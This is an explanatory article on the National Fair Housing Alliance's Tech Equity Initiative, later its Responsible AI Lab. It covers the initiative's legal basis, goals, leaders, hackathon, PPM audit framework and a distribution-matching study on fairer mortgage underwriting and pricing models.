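# The National Fair Housing Alliance's Tech Equity Initiative: founding, aims and leadership

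## Why the initiative was founded and what it set out to do

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights organisation, launched the Tech Equity Initiative in 2021 to remove bias from the algorithms that housing and lending companies use. These algorithms estimate how likely a borrower is to default, set mortgage interest rates, screen tenants for landlords, value homes and direct housing advertisements to some people rather than others. Lisa Rice, NFHA's president and chief executive, oversees the initiative, and Michael Akinwumi, a data scientist, leads it. It now runs as NFHA's Responsible AI Lab.

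The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), founded in 1988, is a consortium of private, non-profit fair housing groups. *Separate and Unequal*, Rice's 2021 testimony to the Senate banking committee, gives the number of groups as more than 200, while NFHA's *Tech Equity Initiative Impact Statement* (2022) gives it as more than 170. Much of their enforcement work relies on the paired test. Two people pose as home-seekers, one from a protected class (a group that anti-discrimination law shields, defined for example by race, sex or disability) and one from outside it, and investigators compare how an agent treats them. This method works better for a conversation with an estate agent than for a bank's formula, where the outcome depends on years of a real person's credit records.

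### The law the initiative relies on

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 prohibits discrimination in housing, including home loans, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits it in all kinds of lending. Stephen Hayes, a civil rights lawyer who had worked at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), explained how both laws apply to algorithms at a hearing in May 2021, transcribed in the House Committee on Financial Services' *Equitable Algorithms* (2021). He said both forbid intentional discrimination and disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a protected class without sufficient justification. A practice lacks that justification if it serves no legitimate interest or serves one that the company could serve in a less discriminatory way, which lawyers call a less discriminatory alternative.

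Suppose a mortgage lender's model approves 70 of every 100 white applicants and 50 of every 100 Black applicants, even though it doesn't use race as an input. The lender can point out that the model serves a legitimate purpose, predicting default. But suppose its analysts build a second model that also considers on-time rent payments, predicts default just as well, and approves 60 of every 100 Black applicants. The second model is a less discriminatory alternative, and the lender will struggle to justify keeping the first.

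Few lenders searched hard for fairer models. Kareem Saleh, whose company FairPlay sells software for finding them, told the same hearing that most lenders just took the credit score out of the model, ran it again and compared the results. This nearly always produced a fairer but less profitable model. Lenders also feared that searching for a fairer model could later serve as evidence that they had known about the bias. Saleh had a product to sell, but Hayes, who advised companies on this kind of testing, also called it "very uneven, and oftentimes nonexistent".

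### From insurance scoring to Facebook

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) was fighting discriminatory automated decision systems long before it hired people to build such systems. Rice (2021), in *How Invidious Discrimination Works and Hurts*, told a House subcommittee that NFHA brought complaints and lawsuits against Prudential and other insurers in the 1990s and early 2000s. The plaintiffs in the Prudential case objected to underwriting rules based on a home's age and market value, to the use of credit scores to decide who could buy homeowners' insurance, and to rating territories that they alleged followed the racial make-up of neighbourhoods. On the page for its current programme, the *Responsible AI Lab*, NFHA describes its early aim as "prohibiting or restricting" such discriminatory systems.

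The same page describes the case against Facebook as the turning point. Facebook had let housing, job and credit advertisers choose their audience by characteristics such as gender, race and national origin. NFHA and several of its members sued, and the parties settled in March 2019. *Equitable Algorithms*, Rice's (2021) written statement for the May hearing, lists eight changes that Facebook agreed to make. These included a separate portal for housing, employment and credit advertisements, with limited targeting options, and a page where any user could search all the housing advertisements. Advertisers would have to certify that they complied with anti-discrimination law. NFHA and the other plaintiffs could test the platform to see whether the reforms worked, and NFHA would help develop training for Facebook's staff.

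Under another term, Facebook agreed to bring in academics, civil rights advocates and others to study unintended bias in the algorithms of social media platforms. Limiting advertisers' targeting options cannot solve this problem, because a platform's software may still learn to show an advertisement mostly to men if men have clicked on it more often.

NFHA says the litigation made it clear that technology was a new civil rights frontier and that it "had to be a leader in this sector". It gave this explanation after the fact, and the first trace of the initiative dates from nearly two years after the settlement. NFHA continued to litigate in the meantime, and in October 2020 it and member groups sued the online estate agency Redfin. They alleged that Redfin was much more likely to offer no service for homes in communities of colour than for homes in predominantly white areas. In 2021 NFHA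 also began to recruit engineers.

### When it began

No launch announcement has been found. The earliest dated record is a recruitment notice, the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Job Announcement Data Engineer* (2021), which names both the Tech Equity team and the Tech Equity Initiative and sets an application deadline of 26 February 2021. On 24 February, Rice spent several pages of her House testimony on biased technology without mentioning the initiative. By April, NFHA was also looking for a data scientist. Its *Job Announcement Data Scientist* (2021) describes a job focused mainly on taking apart open-source fairness tools to find their strengths and weaknesses, along with developing less discriminatory alternatives.

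A National Fair Housing Alliance (2023) press release on its work with FairPlay gives 2021 as the year the team started. The name was in use by February of that year, and on 7 May Rice told the House task force about "our recently-launched Tech Equity Initiative". NFHA seems to have assembled the team over those months rather than opened it on a particular day, so a more exact date is probably not very useful.

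### What Rice told Congress

Rice's statement for the May hearing is the fullest early account of the problem the initiative was meant to solve. She began with borrowers who are missing from credit data. Lenders build credit models largely from credit bureaus' files. Payday lenders and cheque cashers, which cluster in neighbourhoods with few bank branches, typically do not report on-time payments to the bureaus, so always repaying them does not improve a customer's credit record. A model trained on the bureaus' files either cannot score that customer or overestimates the risk. Melissa Koide, who runs the non-profit research group FinRegLab, told the hearing that traditional methods cannot score nearly 30% of African Americans and Hispanics nationally, against 16% of white and Asian people.

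When borrowers do have credit files, those files reflect past discrimination. Credit bureaus do not check whether a debt came from a predatory or discriminatory lender, Rice wrote, so the damage from a bad loan counts against the borrower like any other. She had the same worry about models that value homes. A 2018 Brookings Institution study had found that homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods were appraised at 23% less than homes in mostly white ones, after allowing for house features and nearby amenities. A model trained on such appraisals can learn the same discount.

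Rice's third concern was that pricing software could compound the effects of segregation. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had found that Black and Latino borrowers paid more for mortgages, and had suggested that pricing systems built to maximise profit might be charging more to customers who compared fewer lenders. Rice replied that these borrowers often have fewer banks to compare because of where they live. They could therefore be charged more even when they pose no greater risk.

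Another problem was that developers failed to test their products for discriminatory effects. Rice's example was CrimSafe, a CoreLogic tenant-screening product that could penalise people who had an arrest record but no conviction. Developers who do not look for such effects, or have not been trained to, will miss them. Some cannot look because they have removed race and sex from their data. Rice wanted companies to collect that information and use it to check a model's results, while keeping it out of the decision itself where it would cause discrimination.

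Rice asked for bias checks at every stage, from choosing a model's data to monitoring the model after release. The European Union had proposed its AI regulation a little over two weeks earlier, and she cited it as a useful example because it put credit scoring in a high-risk category with extra duties. She asked Congress to press federal housing and finance agencies to release more loan-level data for research. She also asked it to commission a review of how regulators enforce fair lending law, since the last such review had appeared in 1996. She also called for fair lending training for regulators and technology staff, and for more diversity in the field.

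In the most unusual proposal, Rice suggested that lenders accept a fraction of the applicants they would normally decline, share the risk among themselves by some formula, and learn from the results. A lender never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid, so its next model is trained only on the people it accepted. Statisticians can estimate the missing outcomes, a technique called reject inference, but Rice conceded that the estimates are hard to justify rigorously.

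Some people at the hearing thought algorithms could also widen access to credit. Dave Girouard, chief executive of the lending platform Upstart, said that his company's model had helped banks approve 34% more Black borrowers than a traditional model would have, at interest rates four percentage points lower. These were Upstart's own figures, reported to the CFPB. Koide was more cautious, saying that the limited public research suggested machine learning widened access with some kinds of data and had mixed or even negative effects with others. Rice did not really disagree with either. She argued that AI could help find and correct discrimination if it was designed to do so.

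### Goals, phases and targets

NFHA turned this diagnosis into five goals, which it lists on its programme page, the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Tech Equity Initiative*:

- develop ways of removing bias from technology
- make AI tools more transparent and easier to explain
- advance research on reducing bias
- develop policies for more effective oversight
- support diversity, equity and inclusion in the technology field

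Behind these was a larger ambition, that regulators, developers and consumers would all adopt NFHA's own "gold standard" of algorithmic fairness.

NFHA planned the work in two phases. In the first, it would build a proof-of-concept tool for risk-based pricing, which means setting a borrower's interest rate by the estimated risk of default. The tool would correct both logistic regression, a long-established statistical method, and newer machine learning models, to show that lenders could offer fair prices to women and people of colour. In the second phase, NFHA would build a range of open-source tools and work with industry, regulators, academics and civil rights groups to put fairer methods into use.

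In its 2022 impact statement, NFHA added three numerical targets. The first was to cut the disparity in mortgage denials between people of colour and white applicants from 40–80% to 10–20%. If lenders reject 10 of every 100 white applicants, a disparity of 80% means they reject 18 of every 100 comparable Black applicants, and the target would reduce that to 11 or 12.

The second target was to cut the extra interest that Black and Latino borrowers pay on purchase loans from 5.6–8.63 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) to below 2. On a $300,000 mortgage, this would reduce the extra interest in the first year from roughly $170–$260 to less than $60. The third target was to return to people of colour most of the 11–17% in higher profits that, according to NFHA, companies make on purchase loans.

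NFHA set no deadline for any of the three targets. The comparison groups also vary, with Asian applicants counted among the disadvantaged in the denial figures but grouped with white borrowers in the price benchmark. All the targets describe the whole mortgage market, which a team of about seven people could influence only if lenders or regulators adopted its methods.

### How good the evidence was

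The price targets come from the Berkeley study, by Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse, Richard Stanton and Nancy Wallace. The study relies on how Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, price default risk. When they guarantee a loan, they take on that risk and charge for it according to a published grid. Two borrowers in the same cell of the grid therefore pose the same credit risk to the lender, so if one group still pays more, default risk cannot be the reason.

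The 2019 draft put the cost to Black and Latino borrowers at $765 million a year, but the version published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2022 lowered this to "over $450 million". The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) still used the draft's figure in its impact statement in late 2022. Rice had written in May 2021 that pricing systems were "likely overpricing" these borrowers, but NFHA now stated as fact that they paid $765 million too much because of discriminatory algorithms. There is good evidence of a price gap but much less that algorithms in particular created it, since the published paper found that online lenders' price gaps on loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were similar to those of other lenders.

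The denial target is based on an investigation by the news organisation The Markup, *The Secret Bias Hidden in Mortgage-Approval Algorithms* (2021). Its reporters analysed more than two million applications for conventional home-purchase loans in the 2019 records that lenders must file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). Holding 17 factors constant, they found that lenders were 80% more likely to reject Black applicants than white applicants. The figures were 70% for Native American, 50% for Asian and Pacific Islander and 40% for Latino applicants. In NFHA's simpler calculation from the same year's data, which Rice gave the Senate, lenders denied Black applicants at almost twice the white rate and Latino applicants at almost one and a half times the white rate.

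Industry groups objected that The Markup had left out credit scores, which weigh heavily in any lending decision. The Markup answered that it could not include them because the CFPB removes them from the public data. This is a fair defence of the reporters, but their analysis still does not account for credit scores.

Using confidential HMDA records that included credit scores, Federal Reserve economists Neil Bhutta, Aurel Hizmo and Daniel Ringo found in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2022) that observable differences in risk, such as lower credit scores and higher leverage, explained most of the racial gap in denials. The remaining gap was about one to two percentage points, and they thought that risk factors missing from their data accounted for at least some of it. On this evidence, unequal treatment of similar applicants plays a much smaller part than The Markup's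 figures suggest.

How much this weakens NFHA's case depends on what one thinks a credit score measures. The Federal Reserve economists examined whether lenders treat people with the same risk profile differently. Rice objected largely to the profile itself, which can understate the reliability of people who borrow outside the banking system, and a study that holds credit scores constant will not detect that. But the study does make the first target harder to reach. If most of the gap comes from scores, debts and down payments, lenders could treat identical applications the same way and still leave most of the gap in place. NFHA would have to find models that predict default as well as the existing ones while relying less on those inputs, or else change the inputs themselves.

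## Who leads the work and how it tried to diversify the field

### Lisa Rice

Rice began working in fair housing at 15, as an intern at the Toledo Fair Housing Center, a civil rights group in the Ohio city where she grew up. She told the Barefoot Innovation Podcast in 2023 that she had expected to become an artist. The centre's head, Shanna Smith, was bringing cases against redlining, in which lenders or insurers refuse to serve certain neighbourhoods, often because of the residents' race. Rice recalled that the centre brought more of these cases than the US Department of Justice did.

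She later ran the centre and built it a reserve fund of more than $10 million, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Lisa Rice Named Chief at NFHA* (2018). She also headed the Northwest Ohio Development Agency, a community development lender, according to FinRegLab's *Lisa Rice*, so she has worked in lending as well as opposed some lenders. At NFHA she became executive vice president and managed fundraising, public policy, communications and enforcement, according to the University of Michigan's *Lisa Rice*. She helped draft parts of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, and helped establish the CFPB's Office of Fair Lending.

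Smith had meanwhile become NFHA's first employee and then its president. When she retired in March 2018, Rice succeeded her. Already, a year before the Facebook settlement, Smith said that Rice would find ways to challenge "the new technologies that foster discrimination", and that companies using algorithms to select tenants or set interest rates would have to consider the effects on fair housing.

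Rice's role in the initiative is mostly to support it within NFHA and speak for it outside. After her May 2021 testimony to the House, she testified to a Senate subcommittee on 31 January 2024, as the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-643* (2024) records. That July she spoke at an event on generative AI held by the FHFA, the federal agency that oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In December 2025 she gave a keynote at the World Summit AI conference in Qatar, according to *The Push for Fair Housing*. She was still president in October 2026, when NFHA (2026) published a statement in her name.

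### Michael Akinwumi

Akinwumi is an applied mathematician with a doctorate from the University of Alberta. He has written on Bluesky that his thesis modelled the dynamics of the Epstein–Barr virus. According to NFHA's *Michael Akinwumi, PhD*, he later led work on machine learning, recommender systems and "governance engineering" for financial technology, banking and insurance. He therefore came from the industries whose models the initiative examines, though NFHA doesn't name his employers.

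He develops NFHA's policies and guidelines on responsible AI, assesses the risks of AI in housing and lending, teaches staff and companies about the rules, and represents NFHA in discussions with industry. His duties also cover "non-algorithmic solutions", which presumably include advising against using an algorithm when a person should make the decision.

His title has changed twice. NFHA (2021) called him Chief Tech Equity Officer on 28 September 2021, and he still had that title in June 2023. NFHA's *Responsible AI Symposium* (2023) shows that he was Chief Responsible AI Officer by October 2023, when NFHA was looking for sponsors for its first AI symposium. The FHFA used the same title for him in July 2024. He is now Chief AI Officer and Head of the Responsible AI Lab, though NFHA's undated job advertisement, *AI Governance Researcher*, also uses the shorter "Chief AI Officer".

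In 2024 he also held a civic science fellowship at Rutgers University's Eagleton Institute. His project was to write guidance on AI regulation for state legislators, according to Civic Science Fellows' *Michael Segun Akinwumi*. He was also using large language models to help legislators evaluate bills, according to Nautilus' *Michael Akinwumi*. The fellowship produced a policy framework for states and an AI Readiness Index, which he co-developed to help state governments judge how prepared they are to use AI.

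### The early team and Frontdoor

In 2022 Akinwumi had a data scientist, a data engineer, a cloud developer and two technology analysts working with him, according to NFHA's *2022 Tech Equity Initiative Impact Statement*. Some of their work served the rest of NFHA rather than the mortgage market. They built one system to extract text from hundreds of thousands of litigation documents, and another to search property websites for possible breaches of fair housing law. A third analysed social media data to help NFHA find new members.

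Their best-known service for the public was Frontdoor, a website for tenants who had fallen behind on rent during the COVID-19 pandemic. Congress had provided more than $46 billion in emergency rental assistance, but many tenants struggled to find the right programme and complete the application. Frontdoor matched them with programmes they qualified for and helped them prepare the paperwork. It took second place in the health and COVID-19 category of the Open Data for Good Grand Challenge. NFHA opened it to the public in March 2022.

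By the end of that year, NFHA reported that Frontdoor had drawn more than 10,000 visitors and that about 667 people had received aid averaging $5,000 each. That is roughly one visitor in fifteen and about $3.3 million in total. NFHA's own figures don't show how many recipients would have found the money anyway. Frontdoor helped some tenants in an emergency, but it had little to do with biased algorithms.

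The Lab's jobs are now more specialised. Jameel Khan joined as an associate data scientist and became an AI research scientist who tests and develops models, according to NFHA's *Jameel Khan*. Hana Samad, whose degree is in history and political science, studies algorithmic fairness and model governance, according to NFHA's *Hana Samad*. NFHA's *Blog* shows that by April 2026 the Lab also had a governance researcher on a "policy track". It isn't clear how many people work at the Lab.

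### How the initiative became the Lab

NFHA seems to have changed the programme's name gradually. In October 2023 it already used "Responsible AI" for the symposium and in Akinwumi's title, but still directed readers to the Tech Equity Initiative. Rice described a "Responsible AI Program" in her Senate statement, which InsuranceNewsNet reprinted as *Senate Banking Subcommittee Issues Testimony From National Fair Housing Alliance President Rice*. By May 2024 NFHA was recruiting for the "Responsible AI Lab" (NFHA, *AI Engineer Intern*, 2024). It now treats the initiative as the Lab's first stage, writing that it set up the Lab "with an initial focus on Tech Equity".

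NFHA divides the Lab's work into five pillars on its programme page. Tech equity covers the original aim of fair access to housing. Privacy means protecting consumers' data while keeping enough of it to detect bias. Explainability concerns consumers' right to know why a system reached a decision. Reliability means allowing only safe and valid systems. Controllability concerns when a person should decide instead of a machine, such as when the data are poor.

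NFHA uses four different headings on the Lab's 2026 website: alignment, policy, safety and security. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. In NFHA's example, a system told to maximise housing placements might place families quickly in homes that are unsafe or don't suit them. Safety means that systems stay reliable in unfamiliar conditions and that people can correct them or shut them down. Security means protecting systems from attackers, who might corrupt a system's training data or trick it into ignoring its instructions.

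| Subject | Initiative's goals | Lab's five pillars | Lab's 2026 areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Remove it from technology | Tech equity | No separate area |
| Transparency | Make AI easier to explain | Explainability | Part of alignment |
| Oversight | Develop better policies | Part of controllability | Policy |
| Research | Advance work on reducing bias | Part of every pillar | Part of every area |
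| Privacy | Not named | Privacy | No separate area |
| Dependable systems | Not named | Reliability | Safety |
| Attacks on AI | Not named | Not named | Security |
| Workforce diversity | Support it in technology | Not named | Not named |

"Tech equity" was first the name of the whole programme and then one of five pillars, and NFHA no longer uses it as a heading. NFHA now mentions medical diagnosis, criminal justice and autonomous vehicles as well as housing. The shift towards alignment was deliberate. In December 2025, Akinwumi wrote on Bluesky that 2026 would be "The Year of Alignment" for him.

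The work has changed less than the headings. In 2025 the Lab published research on less discriminatory algorithms and on bias in property descriptions written by language models, according to NFHA's *Research*. The Lab has also advertised a $10,000 fellowship in AI alignment, described in NFHA's *AI Alignment Fellow*, but the fellow will study a familiar problem in fair lending, which is that a lender often can't fully satisfy both individual and group fairness. Individual fairness means treating similar applicants alike, while group fairness compares outcomes between groups such as Black and white borrowers.

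NFHA also uses some of the new terms in its own way. In its July 2026 policy principles, NFHA (2026) defines alignment first as compliance with applicable laws, which is narrower than pursuing what people intend. The Lab's safety internship is about measuring how data centres affect nearby communities, according to NFHA's *AI Safety Intern*. That may be worth studying, but it differs from the research on reliable and correctable systems that the Lab describes as safety on its website.

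### The symposium and who pays for the work

NFHA held its first Responsible AI Symposium in January 2024 and its third from 30 March to 1 April 2026. The event brings together regulators, companies, researchers and civil rights groups. NFHA wants to persuade them that protecting civil rights does not hold back innovation, and to share ways of building and governing AI that reflect this. General admission in 2026 cost $325 and student admission $50, according to NFHA's *2026 Responsible AI Symposium*.

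The 2026 programme included a documentary about AI, panels on data centres and corporate governance, and a conversation with Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland was to give a keynote, according to NFHA's *National Fair Housing Alliance Convenes Elected Officials, Civil Rights Leaders, and Technologists* (2026). NFHA's summary after the event described the topics but reported no commitments from the companies or officials who came. The symposium gives the Lab access to people who could adopt its methods, but it's hard to tell whether any of them have done so as a result.

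The symposium also brings in money from sponsors. For the first one, NFHA sought five to seven sponsors at $50,000 each. In return, a sponsor could sit on a panel or introduce one. The 2026 sponsors were Rocket, Nationwide, JPMorgan Chase, Zillow, Google, Meta, Truist, Airbnb, Bilt, Cotality and the National Association of Realtors. Google, Meta, Nationwide and Zillow also had speakers on the panels.

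Some of these companies lend money, sell insurance or run housing platforms, so the Lab's research could affect their business. NFHA had sued Meta when it was still called Facebook. There is no evidence that sponsors influence what the Lab studies or publishes, but the relationship matters because the group wants to audit the same industries.

The Ford Foundation funds the University of Michigan programme through which the university and NFHA surveyed state bills on AI. The Rita Allen Foundation funded Akinwumi's fellowship, according to NFHA's *Dr. Michael Akinwumi*. A large data company that NFHA does not name donated mortgage records for millions of consumers. NFHA does not appear to publish a separate budget for the Lab, so it's unclear how much of the Lab's funding comes from companies.

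### What happened to the diversity goal

Diversity was the one early goal that NFHA could begin to meet through its own hiring. NFHA pursued it mainly for two reasons: Black people made up only 7% of the technology workforce and Latino people 8%, according to Pew Research Center figures that NFHA cited, and NFHA believed that diverse teams would build fairer systems. Akinwumi argued in Associations Now's *Housing Group Hosts Hackathon to Promote Tech Equity* that developers should represent the people their models affect, and said that the modelling teams at some financial institutions did not.

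NFHA started with its own team. Akinwumi set up an internship programme and took on and mentored three young people of colour, all of whom NFHA later hired. In 2022 it reported that the team was 43% women and 71% people of colour, which would fit a team of seven with three women and five people of colour. It listed only six staff, including Akinwumi, so it may have counted Rice as well. In a team of seven, the departure of one of the three women would have cut the share of women from 43% to 33%.

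The internships succeeded for three people, but we can learn little from them about the wider field. NFHA also reported that one of the four largest US banks was interested in working with it to diversify the bank's modelling team. It did not name the bank, and there is no sign of what came of this.

The evidence that diverse teams build fairer models is thin. NFHA appealed to its own experience and cited a 2015 article by Galinsky and colleagues, *Maximizing the Gains and Minimizing the Pains of Diversity*, to support the idea that diversity makes groups analyse information more critically. That idea concerns decision-making in general. NFHA cited no study that gave diverse and less diverse teams the same data and compared the models they built, which is what testing its claim would require.

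Diversifying the field could still help, probably most when a team is deciding what to test for. Someone who grew up around payday lenders might notice that a credit file leaves out on-time payments, and ask whether the model is treating missing data as risk. But NFHA's own tests on HMDA data showed that a basic model reproduces unfair denial rates unless its developers actively correct for them. A diverse team still has to test its model and make those corrections, or it will build a biased model too.

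The other reason for the goal still holds. If Black and Latino people are shut out of well-paid technology jobs, that is a problem whether or not their presence would change a mortgage model.

The largest effort to reach people outside NFHA was a hackathon, a short contest in which teams build software or analyse data. Thirty people took part at American University in Washington from 16 to 18 June 2023, according to UrbanGeekz's *NFHA Hosts Hackathon to Remove AI Bias in Housing & Lending Sectors* (2023). NFHA had approached computer science departments at historically Black colleges and enlisted UrbanGeekz, a technology news site focused on diversity, to promote the event. According to NFHA's *2023 Tech Equity Hackathon* (2023), the organisation paid for travel, meals and accommodation, which made it easier for students without much money to attend.

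The teams tested an automated valuation model, software that estimates what a home is worth. They had to measure any racial bias in its estimates, find the inputs that caused it, describe the possible harms, and recommend policies that would reduce the bias without making the model less accurate. The winning team of three received $25,000, the runners-up received $15,000, and everyone else received $100. When NFHA (2023) announced the winners, it did not say how much bias the teams had found or how they had reduced it. It also did not give the participants' race or sex, so readers cannot judge how well the recruitment worked.

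UrbanGeekz reported that NFHA planned another hackathon for 2024, and Akinwumi hoped to bring the contest to high schools, where students begin choosing what to study. NFHA's *Responsible AI Hackathon 2025* shows that the date later moved to autumn 2025. There is no sign that NFHA held a second hackathon in either year.

NFHA did hold a contest for start-up companies at the symposium, where founders present their AI products to judges and investors. *Come Pitch AI Solutions that Align with Civil and Human Rights* lists innovative technology, relevance to the theme, potential social benefit and a plan for reaching the market as the four criteria, but not the founders' backgrounds. Five companies took part in 2026. The contest can help people who already run a technology company, but it does much less than the hackathon to bring new people into the field.

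NFHA therefore now seems to pursue the diversity goal mainly in small ways. The Lab still offers internships, though its alignment fellowship calls for original mathematical research and so suits people who already have advanced training. NFHA also built the goal into PPM, the auditing framework it published in 2022, which has auditors examine both a model and the make-up of the team behind it.

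## How it audits and corrects lending algorithms

### The PPM framework

The initiative's first technical product was an auditing method. In *Purpose, Process, and Monitoring* (PPM), Akinwumi, Rice and Sharma (2022) set out what an auditor should check before a company builds a model, while it builds it, and after it starts using it. They wrote that traditional fair lending analysis often looks narrowly at a model's individual inputs and statistical outputs. A reviewer doing that analysis might check that a lender's model doesn't use race or an obvious stand-in for it, then compare approval rates between groups. An auditor using the PPM framework also asks why the lender wanted the model, which other models it tried, and whether the model still works as intended a year later.

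In the Purpose stage, the auditor asks what problem the company wants to solve and whose interests the solution serves. An underwriting model can minimise defaults or maximise profit, and these goals can lead to different decisions about the same applicant. The auditor also checks how well the data represent each protected class, how the company plans to measure fairness, and how the cut-off score affects each group. The auditor may conclude at this stage that the company should not build the system because the potential harm is too great.

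The Process stage covers the model's development. The auditor examines the make-up of the team, how each input varies between protected classes, and whose records have gaps. Developers must show how they chose the inputs, whether they tested for proxies (inputs that stand in for race or another protected trait), and how they picked the final model from the candidates. They should also have evidence that it is the least discriminatory model that meets the company's goal. The auditor then reviews explanations of the model's decisions for some of the applicants it scored highest and lowest, including people from every racial group.

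Monitoring compares the data a model scores in use with the data it was trained on. Suppose rent history is missing from 5% of the training files but from 20% of the files the model later scores. The model may rate many people as risky because of a blank field, and if most of them are people of colour, a model that passed its first review has become discriminatory. The auditor can recommend that the company retrain, patch or retire it. This stage also covers attacks on privacy, such as attempts to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

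Akinwumi and colleagues built the framework on existing standards, including 2011 guidance on model risk from US banking regulators, and added fairness checks at each step. The framework is more a list of questions than a test, because it has no pass mark and doesn't specify how much accuracy a lender should give up for a fairer model. Using it requires the company's cooperation, since most of the answers are in the company's data, code and development records.

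NFHA reported in 2022 that Ohio's state government was using the framework to check systems it owned, developed or operated. NFHA's own team had used it to audit an automated valuation model for homes and was auditing a model that infers age and sex from photographs. NFHA also named the Urban Institute, a research organisation, as a user. These reports don't include the audits' findings or show whether anyone changed a model as a result.

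### Comparing the existing tools

In 2022 NFHA reviewed nine open-source tools for correcting biased models and studied three in depth: IBM's AI Fairness 360, Microsoft's Fairlearn and scikit-fairness. It chose these three for their scope, ease of use, range of algorithms and community support, and tried some of the techniques on HMDA data. It found that each tool could pursue only one objective at a time, so a developer could reduce bias against one group but could not reduce it for several groups at once or improve accuracy in the same step.

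NFHA also reported that none of the tools included disparate impact as a measure of fairness. Taken literally, this is wrong, because AI Fairness 360's source code has a function called "disparate_impact", which divides the rate of favourable outcomes in the disadvantaged group by the rate in the advantaged group. Its list of features also includes a "disparate impact remover".

NFHA may have meant that no tool applied the full legal test, which would be a fair criticism. Watkins and Chen (2024) explain in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that the software measure comes from a rule of thumb in employment law. Regulators used it to decide which employers might deserve investigation, such as those that hired women at less than four-fifths of the rate for men. The ratio alone would not satisfy a court, which would also want a suitable comparison group, a statistical test, and proof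 that the company's policy caused the gap. The court would then consider the company's justification and whether a less discriminatory alternative existed.

But NFHA didn't explain its claim this way, and two years later it used the same ratio as its main measure of fairness in underwriting.

### How distribution matching works

Because the existing tools were limited, NFHA looked for a technique that could serve several objectives at once. It tested one with FairPlay, which sells software for finding fairer models. *Improving Mortgage Underwriting and Pricing Outcomes for Protected Classes through Distribution Matching* (Merrill, Jones and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, which NFHA also published as *Unlocking Fairness*.

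Developers normally train a model on past loans and measure its errors with a formula called a loss function. The training software repeatedly adjusts the model to reduce the loss. In this study, the underwriting model was trained to predict which loans would fall 60 days behind within four years, and the pricing model to predict each loan's interest rate.

Distribution matching adds another quantity to the loss. After the model scores all the borrowers, the software compares the spread of scores in a protected group with the spread in a control group, such as white borrowers. It measures the difference with a statistic called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only when the two spreads are identical. In simplified form:

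total loss = prediction error + weight × difference between the groups' scores

Training reduces both prediction errors and differences between groups' scores. A weight sets how much those differences count. With a weight of zero, this is an ordinary model, and a larger weight pushes the groups' scores closer together. If the scores had the same distribution in every group, any cut-off would approve the same share of each group. Developers can add a term to the training formula for each group, and FairPlay's team did so simultaneously for Black, Hispanic and Native American borrowers and for women. Race and sex affected the training, but the finished model did not use them as inputs to score borrowers.

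An older approach trains a second model, called an adversary, against the first. This can be slow and unstable because the two models have opposing objectives. Distribution matching has no adversary, so developers can use standard training software with few changes.

### What the study found

CoreLogic, whose tenant-screening product Rice had criticised in 2021, supplied the data. FairPlay's team used about 3.2 million loans that lenders had made between 2010 and 2016, including 65,250 in the Los Angeles area. They trained the models on loans from 2010 to 2014 and tested them on loans from 2015 and 2016. The baseline was the same kind of model, trained on the same data but without the matching terms. No lender used this baseline, so the study cannot show how much fairer a real lender would become.

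For underwriting, the study measures disparity with the adverse impact ratio, which is the protected group's approval rate divided by the control group's. A ratio of 1 means equal rates. For pricing, it uses the standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average interest rates divided by a measure of how widely rates vary. A value of 0 means equal average prices.

| Models | Approval ratio, baseline | Approval ratio, with matching | Price gap, baseline | Price gap, with matching |
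|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, linear | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| US, nonlinear | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Los Angeles, linear | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Los Angeles, nonlinear | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The 13% in the study's headline is the rise in the ratio of Black to white approval rates from 0.75 to 0.85. If a lender approved 80 of every 100 white applicants, it would approve 60 of every 100 Black applicants at a ratio of 0.75 and 68 at 0.85. The shortfall from equal approval rates drops from 0.25 to 0.15, or by 40%, so "13%" arguably understates the result.

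The figures are rough, though, because the team rounded them to the nearest 0.05. The true improvement behind a move from 0.75 to 0.85 could be anywhere from about 6% to 21%. Accuracy, also rounded, stayed at 0.80 in both national underwriting models, which means that when given one loan that fell behind and one that didn't, the model could pick the riskier one about 80% of the time. Merrill and colleagues add that several fairer models matched the baseline to the second decimal place.

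The pricing results are harder to interpret. The study reports that the national gaps fell by 50% and 29%, but it calculates these percentages from the final values. The reductions are 33% and 22% when measured from the starting values, as is usual. The nonlinear Los Angeles model did not improve. The study's summary gives the overall reduction as "upwards of 20 percent", while NFHA gives it as "up to 20%" on its research page, which makes 20% the maximum rather than the minimum.

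Even a 20% reduction would leave NFHA far from its own pricing target. If Black borrowers paid 8 basis points more than white borrowers, a 20% cut would leave a gap of 6.4 basis points. The target is below 2, which would require a cut of more than 75%. This example only illustrates scale, because the study did not measure the gap in basis points. The study also compared average prices without holding credit risk constant, whereas the target concerns borrowers who pose the same risk.

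### How far to trust it

The most serious problem is that the data contained no rejected applications. Everyone in the test had already satisfied a real lender, so the study couldn't identify people whom lenders had wrongly turned away, the group Rice's proposal to accept some declined applicants was meant to find. To imitate rejection, the team had each underwriting model approve the top five-sixths of the loans and treated the rest as denied. Because this fixed the approval rate, each extra approval for one borrower meant a denial for another.

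Apart from race and sex, the records also held only two facts about borrowers themselves: a credit score and the ratio of debt payments to income. The ratio was missing for 59% of records. The pricing models lacked the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds, which lenders often use to set mortgage rates. About one HMDA record in 12 appeared more than once in the training data, which distorted the statistics.

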